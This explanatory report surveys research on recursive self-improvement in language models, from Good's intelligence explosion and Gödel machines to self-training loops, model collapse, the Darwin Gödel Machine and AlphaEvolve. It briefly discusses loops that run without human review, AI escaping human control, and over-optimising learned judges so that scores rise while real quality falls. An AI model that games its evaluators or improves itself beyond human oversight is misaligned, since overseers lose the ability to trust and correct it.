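# Whether language models could recursively improve their own capabilities, and how experts and the public assess this

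## What recursive self-improvement would mean for a language model

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement increases their ability to make the next. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an AI system that designs and builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. This was a thought experiment for decades, but Conitzer thinks it is now plausible because current systems are good enough at programming, mathematics and sustained, coherent work.

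Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some include any use of AI to help make better models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work without human involvement. RSI has been happening for years under the broader definition, because engineers already use each generation of models to help write the code for the next, but it is still a goal under the stricter one. Much of the disagreement about whether RSI has started comes from this difference in definition.

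### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers produce the weights in stages.

In pretraining, a network with random initial weights is trained on a very large amount of text. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the text. The resulting network continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

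Later training makes the model usable. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is right or a change is an improvement, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person.

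After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a model running in a loop with tools and memory, so the same model called once is not an agent.

A model can intervene at every stage.

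| Stage | What a model could do there | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Write, filter or rank the training text; propose a new network design or faster training code | The successor's weights |
| Later training | Supply example answers, invent practice tasks, score attempts, write the scoring rules | The weights of the next version |
| Use inside a scaffold | Revise its own answer; edit its prompts, tools and stored notes; adjust weights during use | The answer, the scaffold, or the weights for that session |
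| Research behind all of these | Propose hypotheses, run experiments, find better algorithms | The way a laboratory builds its next model |

These interventions differ a lot in how long they last. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer is lost when the episode ends. A weight update made during use typically lasts a session, while edits to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Training data carries over to the next generation of models. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, count AI-made or AI-selected training data as one form of the recursive loop, and they think it is plausibly happening already through models that reason at length before answering.

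Still, a model can do everything in the table without any recursion. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test: does a change that the system keeps alter how it produces the next improvement? Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, put the same test into two equations. They wrote them for robots, but nothing in them is specific to robots:

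- x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t)), with φ(t) as the procedure behind U
- φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

Here x is the learner, D is the experience it gathers in round t, and φ is the improver, the set of procedures that select data, construct feedback and accept or reject updates. Ordinary training changes x but not φ. Recursion begins when the system revises φ and uses the revised version to make the next update to x.

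Suppose a model trains on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems and gets better at mathematics. Only x has changed. If the model then rewrites the filter that picks which solutions to train on, and the next round uses the new filter, φ has changed too. Han and colleagues set a demanding standard for showing that the new filter is better. Both filters must start from the same model and get the same budget, and their results must be compared on independent tests. This comparison is easy to skip because a system that has rewritten its own training procedure looks impressive whether or not the rewrite helped.

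### Where the idea comes from

The classic argument is older than language models by half a century. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set it out in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Laid out in steps, with the fourth made explicit, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
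3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and would design better machines again.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument has recently moved from philosophy into the news. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) quoted Good's line that such a machine "could design even better machines" in an item about laboratories close to automating their own AI development.

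The first three steps are hard to dispute, because the definition does most of the work. Nearly all the weight falls on the move from the fourth to the fifth. Better designers could keep producing better designers while the gains shrink. If the first redesign adds 10 points of capability, the second 5 and the third 2.5, the process goes on forever and never adds more than 20. An intelligence explosion, in the sense of self-improvement that speeds up with each round and yields very large gains in a short time, needs the gains to hold up or grow. Genewein and colleagues trace the mathematics of the explosive case to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If the growth rate itself rises with the level of capability, growth is hyperbolic and would in theory reach infinity in finite time. They also note that real, finite systems usually run into friction well before that and trace an S-shaped curve. Where the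 friction starts for automated AI research, they say, is unknown. (The quantity that matters most here, returns to research effort, is something economists have tried to estimate.)

Good also assumed a more capable starting machine than now seems necessary. His machine already beats everyone at everything, but a loop could begin with a system that is only good at AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a machine of this kind, which may start with modest abilities but can modify its own architecture. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented it as a variation on Alan Turing's "child machine", which would start simple and learn by instruction. A seed AI accumulates knowledge as a child machine does, but it also changes the part of itself that does the learning (φ in the notation above).

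Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave the idea its most exact form in *Gödel Machines*, first circulated in 2003. A Gödel machine starts with software that contains axioms: a formal description of its hardware, of its own code, of whatever it knows about its environment, and of a utility function that defines what counts as success. Part of that software is a proof searcher. It works systematically through pairs, each consisting of a candidate program and a candidate proof, until it finds a proof of one particular kind of theorem:

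utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the present code

The program then switches to the rewrite. Continuing with the present code includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting for a better rewrite would not be worthwhile. Schmidhuber could therefore claim that each rewrite is globally optimal and not a local improvement that blocks a larger one. The guarantee covers even rewrites that destroy the proof searcher, as he notes in *2006* (2007), a retrospective on the history of AI.

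That guarantee holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function, and the machine must pass over any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there can be useful improvements that it cannot prove useful, however much computing power it has. No one has built a full implementation. Language models face a more basic obstacle, because nobody can write down axioms that would imply that a given change to the weights will make the model a better programmer. Current self-modifying systems therefore test changes instead of proving that they help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after Schmidhuber's design, changes itself, tests the result and keeps an archive of variants. This is workable, but passing a test gives much weaker assurance than a proof about what happens outside the test.

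### Why the loop runs through a laboratory

Seed AI and the Gödel machine both suggest a single program that edits its own source code. But a language model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. Hardly any weight has a meaning that a person or a model could read and improve by hand, so weights can't usefully be treated as source code. The only known general way to make a model broadly more capable is to train it, which takes data, a great many chips, working code and a way to tell whether the result is better.

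The system that improves itself is a research organisation with models inside it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself. The loop can pass through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system in this way and includes two quantities that are easy to overlook when picturing a lone program. One is delay, the time between a gain in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. The other is loss, since only part of the potential gain may remain after evaluation, training and deployment.

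In one cycle of such a loop, agents running on the current model might write training code and test ideas in small experiments. Researchers and automated tests would pick the ideas worth keeping. The laboratory would then do a long training run and evaluate the new model. The improvement would feed into the next cycle only once the agents were running on the new model.

Many specialists work along that path. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a reprint from The Economist, lists people who work on theory, coders, systems engineers who scale toy models up to production, people who find or generate new training data, and safety teams. AI helps some of them more than others. According to the article, some work is likely to stay human for some time, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that no one has digitised. Algorithm design also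 looked safe from automation until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its history as a gradual shift of this work toward AI. According to its essay *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote all the code from 2021 to 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and in 2025 began handing whole files to coding agents. Chen and colleagues describe the rest of the spectrum, from today's agents that delegate to other agents to agents that would design and train their successors. They use the stages as vocabulary but don't treat the essay as evidence, which seems right because the company is describing its own product.

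A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that developers have to check its code line by line because AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. Choosing the goal and judging the result are both parts of φ, so a model that writes most of the code while people do these two things is working within an improvement procedure that is not its own.

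### Two axes and five levels

Research papers use "self-improvement" for nearly everything discussed so far, from a model that fixes a typo in its draft to an agent that rewrites its own software. Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers by two questions.

The first is what the system improves. In 393 papers, it improves its behaviour during use, for example by revising answers or editing scaffolds. In 340, it improves the model's weights by training on data or rewards that the model helped to make. Another 318 deal with the evaluator, the survey's general term for what this report calls a verifier, and 139 deal with the research process itself. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. The survey's most useful decision is to give the evaluator its own category, because improvement has to be defined by some standard, and a system with a bad evaluator will improve toward the wrong thing.

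The second question is how closed the loop is, which the survey measures by who or what validates a change. A person may review every change; an automatic signal may score changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment; or the system may generate, validate and apply changes without human review. Combining the two questions gives a grid of twelve cells. Most of the literature falls in the middle row, with automatic scoring and human audit, and the fully closed row has few entries in any column.

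Chen and colleagues use the grid to distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI, which are often described in the same terms. In bounded self-refinement, a model improves its own output, training data or tools against a fixed outside measure, and the gains level off. Open-ended RSI also changes the measure or the process of improvement, with no fixed reference point. They place the gradual transition between the two where a system rewrites its own definition of "better" and no human reviews the change.

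The survey's classifications call for some caution because keyword rules did most of the sorting and a single annotator made the corrections. About three quarters of the papers date from 2026, and the survey includes the leading laboratories' work only where they have published it. Its axes also take the objective as given, so a system can count as "closed" even if a person chose its goal. A fully closed loop, in which people do not choose goals, judge results or approve changes, is therefore a stricter standard than the survey's bottom row.

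In September 2026 Duan and colleagues proposed a different ordering in "The Last AI Built by Humans", a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *Could AI ever build itself?* Their scale has five levels. At the low end people still lead development and AI carries out improvements, and at the top the system improves the improvement process itself. Other researchers have begun to place their work on the scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, puts its own loop at the first three levels and explicitly does not claim the fifth. The scale grades autonomy, which Han and colleagues observe is different from strength of evidence, and a system could run without any supervision and still make no progress.

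### Assistance, acceleration and a loop that sustains itself

Three claims about AI in laboratories tend to slide into one another, and they need different evidence.

**AI assists research.** This is measured by uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a person or team. Few people now seriously doubt that AI does some of the work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. They note that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code.

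**AI speeds up progress.** This claim concerns a whole laboratory or the whole field. AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster capabilities advance than they did in a stated earlier period. It includes speed-ups from any cause, such as more chips or more money. Uplift also does not translate directly into acceleration. Suppose a research cycle has ten days of coding and twenty days of waiting for a training run. Agents that make the coding five times faster, an uplift of 5, shorten the cycle from 30 days to 22, which makes it about 1.4 times faster. Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear how much AI is currently accelerating research. No laboratory systematically reports what share of its research it has automated, or how much of its models' improvement came from AI-generated ideas.

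**The speed-up sustains itself.** This requires the gain from each round to speed up the next by enough to offset whatever makes further progress harder. The invented cycle doesn't meet this condition. Even if coding were instantaneous, the twenty days of waiting would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed a factor of 1.5 unless the better models also made the runs shorter or reduced the number needed. A laboratory could therefore work 1.4 times as fast as before, permanently, without having a self-sustaining loop.

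The third claim is also separate from whether people are still involved. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, which is good evidence that people are still part of every publicly known loop. It does not settle whether AI progress is leading to further progress. A loop without people could stall after two rounds, while feedback could be strong in a laboratory where people still choose the goals, if they can check and use AI's contributions quickly.

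## Language models trained on their own output

A language model can improve by training on its own output. It attempts a set of problems, trains on the attempts that a verifier accepts, and repeats the process with the updated weights. In most versions, only the weights change between rounds.

Zelikman and colleagues gave the cycle its standard form in 2022 with STaR. Their model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers, a filter kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and the model trained on what remained. People don't have to write worked solutions, but they still have to supply the questions and answers. The filter also keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Chen and colleagues describe a later method, ReST-MCTS*, that tries to avoid this by scoring the intermediate steps.

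In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had the same model write responses and judge them, so that training could improve both its writing and its judging. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive. They also trace the typical failure of such loops to this setup, in which the writer and judge share weights and so tend to make the same mistakes.

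Many newer systems use reinforcement learning, which learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. A common version samples a group of attempts at each problem and computes, for each one:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a drawback, because the problems a model can't yet solve are the ones it most needs to learn from.

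### What an imperfect verifier lets through

If a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, eight independent attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. There is usually a correct answer to train on, then, but the difficulty is identifying it.

Take a verifier that is right 90% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are correct and it passes 180 of them. It also passes 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The training set then has 260 answers, of which only 69% are correct. That is still far better than the model's own 20%, so a first round of training could well help. But the same verifier does much worse on harder problems:

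| Model's success rate | Chance that eight attempts include a correct one | Correct share of accepted answers, verifier right 90% of the time | Correct share, verifier right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 34% | 32% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 8% | 50% |

When a model answers only 1% of problems correctly, even a verifier that is 99% accurate passes as many wrong answers as right ones. A training loop that moves on to harder problems therefore needs an increasingly accurate verifier.

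The table also assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the model's, which is unlikely when a model judges itself. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues on rewards tied to the model's own confidence. Such rewards favour confident mistakes, so each round strengthens the errors the model already made with the most confidence.

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by how trustworthy they are. Proof checkers come first because they never accept an invalid proof. Tests and program execution come second because they are reliable but incomplete, followed by learned judges and then the model's own confidence. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been stronger with higher-ranked verifiers, but they present this as a qualitative pattern in the papers they surveyed and have not measured it.

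### Problems that the model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written problem set as well. One model both proposes the tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one missing, so the model must predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits the examples. Python runs the code to produce the answer key, so nobody has to write one.

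The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer gets:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s in every other case

The reward rule discourages the proposer from setting trivial or impossible tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest rewards for tasks the solver rarely solves. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5.

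Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. All the practice tasks involved programming, yet the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-weight models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The system also beat earlier systems trained on human-curated problems by an average of 1.8 points. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models had already been pretrained on human text.

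*Absolute Zero* is closer to recursion than STaR because the model chooses its own practice problems and training changes how it chooses them. The reward formula and the Python interpreter stay fixed. However, Chen and colleagues report that in self-play, proposers tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that satisfy the reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn.

### Model collapse

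A loop with no verifier has a worse problem, model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models when more and more AI-generated data goes into training their successors.

Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences sampled from the previous model's output. The chance that a sample misses the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once that happens, the next model can't recover the fact. Over many generations, rare facts disappear while common ones survive. Sampling is one of three sources of error that the review describes. The other two are that a network can't represent the data exactly and that training doesn't find the best network available.

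The best-known experiments are by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that indiscriminate training on model output did irreversible damage, making rare events vanish and narrowing the models' behaviour. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, lists similar findings from other groups: image generators collapsed visibly, code models got worse, and language models' fluency and factual accuracy diverged. Guo and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), found that vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied across generations.

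The usual objection is that these experiments discarded the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this argument in "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024, cited in *NeMo Data Designer*, 2026) and proposed adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. In the example above, the original 1,000 sentences would stay in every training set, so the rare fact could become a smaller share of the data but could not disappear.

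Theoretical results support both sides, depending on the assumptions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for a simple bell-curve distribution when synthetic data fully replaces real data. After T generations, the expected distance from the original data is at least 1 − exp(−cT²), where c shrinks as the samples get larger. It also finds that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the result. However, *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

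These results conflict less than they seem to, because "collapse" means different things in different studies. A model can stop benefiting from more data without getting worse each generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and its own requires only that a model do significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A laboratory that keeps its real data has good reason to expect that it can avoid a decline with each generation, but much less reason to expect generated text to be as useful as human text. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established how much outside input is enough.

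Unlike these experiments, the training cycle at the start of this section uses a verifier, which adds outside information each round by rejecting wrong answers. Keeping only correct answers can still narrow the range of solutions a model produces, because correct solutions that were already common get most of the reinforcement.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether training on rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems in a single attempt, while pass@256 roughly indicates how many it can solve at all.

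Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models, which have had no reward training, caught up with their reward-trained versions when both got enough attempts. They concluded that current reward training mainly makes existing solutions easier to find. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They also built a hybrid of the base and reward-trained models. It samples from the base model except where the two models' top choices for the next token differ, and there it takes the reward-trained model's choice.

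| Attempts per problem | Base model | Reward-trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Reward training nearly doubled the score on a single attempt, but the advantage was gone by 256 attempts. A hybrid of the base model and the reward-trained model, which took about 4% of its tokens from the latter, recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain in the main experiment. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The reward-trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers cut accuracy from 10% to under 5%. The benefit seems to come from making the right choice at a few points.

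The hybrid also complicates Yue and colleagues' conclusion. It beat the reward-trained model by about 6 points at 256 attempts, so the reward-trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 score suggests. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reward training created new lines of reasoning.

Pass@256 probably overstates base models' ability on this test, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Cai and colleagues cite studies that also consider the reasoning and find results more favourable to reward training. Other researchers argue directly that models gain new abilities. Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that models learn new skills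 by combining old ones.

Cai and colleagues report some of the clearest numbers on that side. Their method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, then trains the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them. The model solves ten of these only after many attempts and has not solved the other ten in 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, and the whole procedure is repeated for three rounds in total. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that the limit can move, but weaker evidence for self-improvement, because the teacher supplied what the model could not find for itself.

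Some of the narrowing also depends on how the reward is designed. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) tested a method that uses no answer key and treats the model's most common answer as correct. The method raised one 8-billion-weight model's single-attempt accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 33.8% to 63.8%, but its pass@16 on a set of science questions fell from 85.7% to 71.5%. A variant that also rewards novelty reached a similar single-attempt score and did better at 16 attempts on all five benchmarks.

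On balance, the standard recipe seems mainly to improve reliability, at least in the small models that outside researchers can afford to train. That can still make a big practical difference. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model completes it 0.5% of the time when each step has a 90% chance of success, and 61% of the time when each step has a 99% chance. But a loop that only makes existing solutions more reliable stops improving once the model dependably solves everything it could once solve occasionally, unless new problems, a teacher or many more attempts extend what it can solve. For a problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, while a group of 256 contains none only 8% of the time.

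### Where gains levelled off

In published experiments, language models trained on their own output tend to improve quickly and then level off. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) tracked Qwen3-14B on four mathematics competitions. The model's average accuracy rose from 21.4% to 66.4% by step 30 and was 65.2% at step 50, while its average answer grew from about 15,900 tokens to about 20,000. Chen and colleagues describe a worse outcome in a study of code training, where single-attempt accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was checkable.

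In the most ambitious attempt to hand the whole process to AI, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026, *A-Evolve-Training*) had agents carry out the later training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights over several weeks. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked code. One reran the baseline to measure noise, and the other seven each tried a different change to the data or training recipe. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search plan, under rules it could not edit. The final model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA reasoning competition, which placed it 8th of roughly 4,000 entries at the start of June 2026. The best human entry scored 0.87.

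In later rounds, the agents raised their internal test score to a record 0.93–0.94, largely by improving on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score stayed at 0.84–0.85. The system then looked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one. Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery, not just optimisation. That seems fair, but the shift depended on a leaderboard that other people maintained and on a fixed rule that the leaderboard outranked the internal test. Because the system also used the leaderboard to guide its search, 0.86 is not quite a score on unseen data.

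In the final version of the system, every round returned to the original starting point instead of building on the previous round's model, and only the search plan and a log of findings carried over. An earlier version, in which specialised agents continued from each other's intermediate work, failed because unmeasured variation accumulated along with the intended changes. *A-Evolve-Training* shows that agents can do this work competitively and learn from earlier rounds, but it doesn't test whether the model they produced would be better at training the next one.

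*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing recursive self-improvement, includes a case in which Qwen3.8-27B was both the researcher and the model being improved. It trained several candidates, compared them and submitted one. That candidate did better on a six-task trial, but on the official evaluation of all 37 tasks the score fell by 0.004. A system that compares several candidates on only six tasks can easily choose one that scored well by chance.

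### Tasks without a verifier

All of these systems could use some outside score. Essays and research proposals have no answer key, so there is no easy way to find out how often the verifier is wrong, and the error rates in the worked example would be unknown.

A model's own criticism is a poor substitute for outside feedback. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies critiqued their own work over ten rounds. The amount of change between rounds fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round led them to make substantive changes again. A separate model can act as judge, and such judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour longer answers and answers like their own. Training a model hard to raise a learned judge's score eventually lowers the real quality of its output,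 even as the score keeps rising. Twelve leading models were also consistently too optimistic when assessing 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had scored for soundness.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tried to close the loop on tasks of this kind. Their method, MASS, uses Qwen3.6-27B as worker, judge and planner. A cycle has two stages:

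1. The model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, specifying each copy's role, what it must report and the order of work. The team does a research task, the model compares the result with its previous best, and it revises the plan.
2. The model runs the best plan for each task 18 times and ranks the results. It then trains on the top 15 with the plan removed from the prompt, so that it learns to work that way without instructions.

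Two cycles raised performance per output token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four research benchmarks. The model also became a better judge by one measure, as its agreement with two stronger outside models rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. A test of the planner is the most relevant to recursion. Lee and colleagues gave the original model plans written before and after the first cycle, and the later plans won 64% of the comparisons. This comes close to the controlled comparison needed to test for recursion, because the worker stayed the same while the improver changed.

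On MLR-Bench, where the model has to produce a machine-learning paper, its average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10. But a missing paper counts as zero, and the model delivered 50 papers in 60 attempts, up from 31. The average score of the delivered papers went from 3.07 to 2.88, though the two sets cover different tasks, so this doesn't show that quality fell. Lee and colleagues say the MLR-Bench evidence does not establish a consistent gain across research tasks. Scores on two coding benchmarks fell by one or two points.

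One control experiment bears on the dispute over whether this training creates new ability. After two cycles, the model delegated work to copies of itself in 87 of 110 runs, compared with 1 of 110 before training. To test whether it had become better at teamwork or only more inclined to use it, the researchers told both the original model and the first-cycle model to organise a team. The first-cycle model's share of wins fell from 62.4% without that instruction to 53.5% with it. Much of the first cycle's training therefore taught the model to do unprompted what the original could already do when asked.

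## Systems that rewrite their own code and tools

A system can also improve without changing its model's weights, by rewriting the scaffold around the model. Unlike the weights, the scaffold is code that a model can read, edit and test within minutes, and people can inspect the edits afterwards.

Most of these systems use the same algorithm, which borrows from biological evolution:

1. Start an archive with one working program.
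2. Pick a program from the archive, usually one of the better ones.
3. Have a language model change it.
4. Run the new version and score it.
5. Add it to the archive if it is good enough, and return to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the two working parts the generator and the evaluator, and notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. The archive is useful because the best program so far isn't always the best one to build on. A rewrite can lower the score at first and still lead to a larger gain later. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that some versions deliberately preserve variety, for example by considering a program's length and complexity as well as its score.

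The loop is recursive only if the programs in the archive are also the ones that make the changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of that kind. Each program in its archive is a coding agent, a Python codebase that gives a language model tools and instructions for working on software. Changing a codebase is a coding task, so the agents can work on their own code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it.

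A cycle begins with the choice of a parent. Each agent's chance is proportional to:

1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's benchmark score and n is the number of its working children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, about twice the 0.047 of an agent that scores 20% and has none. Weak agents are therefore still chosen some of the time.

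OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's log from a task it failed, its attempted fix and the test results, and describes one general improvement as a software issue. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to its own code. The resulting child attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. Only children that solve over 40% of these tasks and rank in the archive's top two attempt another 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score. About half of the children met this condition.

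Over 80 cycles, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agents had added a way to replace specific text in a file. They had also changed their workflow to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

The system improved its scaffold, but the language models' weights never changed, and the agents could not edit the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits how much improving the scaffold can help.

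The 50% is probably a little too high, because it is the best agent's score on tasks that helped to select it. Results on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, show how large this effect can be. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part changed:

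| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Every change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still reached 39%. A fixed improver therefore accounts for 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain, and letting the improved agents make changes accounts for the other 11. Testing a claim of recursion requires this comparison, and the result supports the claim. Improved agents also broke fewer of the new agents they created. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

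It isn't strong evidence, though. The full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed improver, which cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so nobody knows how much of the 11-point gap on SWE-bench would reappear in a second pair of runs. The archive also mattered more than the self-modification, since keeping only the latest agent removed nearly all of the gain.

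Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot result is explained at least as well if the scaffold mostly compensated for o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

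Other systems change some parts that this one held fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This makes sense if an agent that programs well is not necessarily good at improving other programming agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also let the system edit the modification procedure.

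### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) applies the same loop to programs other than itself. The fast Gemini Flash model generates a wide range of ideas, the more capable Gemini Pro generates more considered ones, and automatic tests score the resulting programs.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix multiplication kernel, a low-level routine that runs repeatedly on the chips during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large multiplications into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

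The difference follows from a simple formula. If a routine takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then:

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f / s

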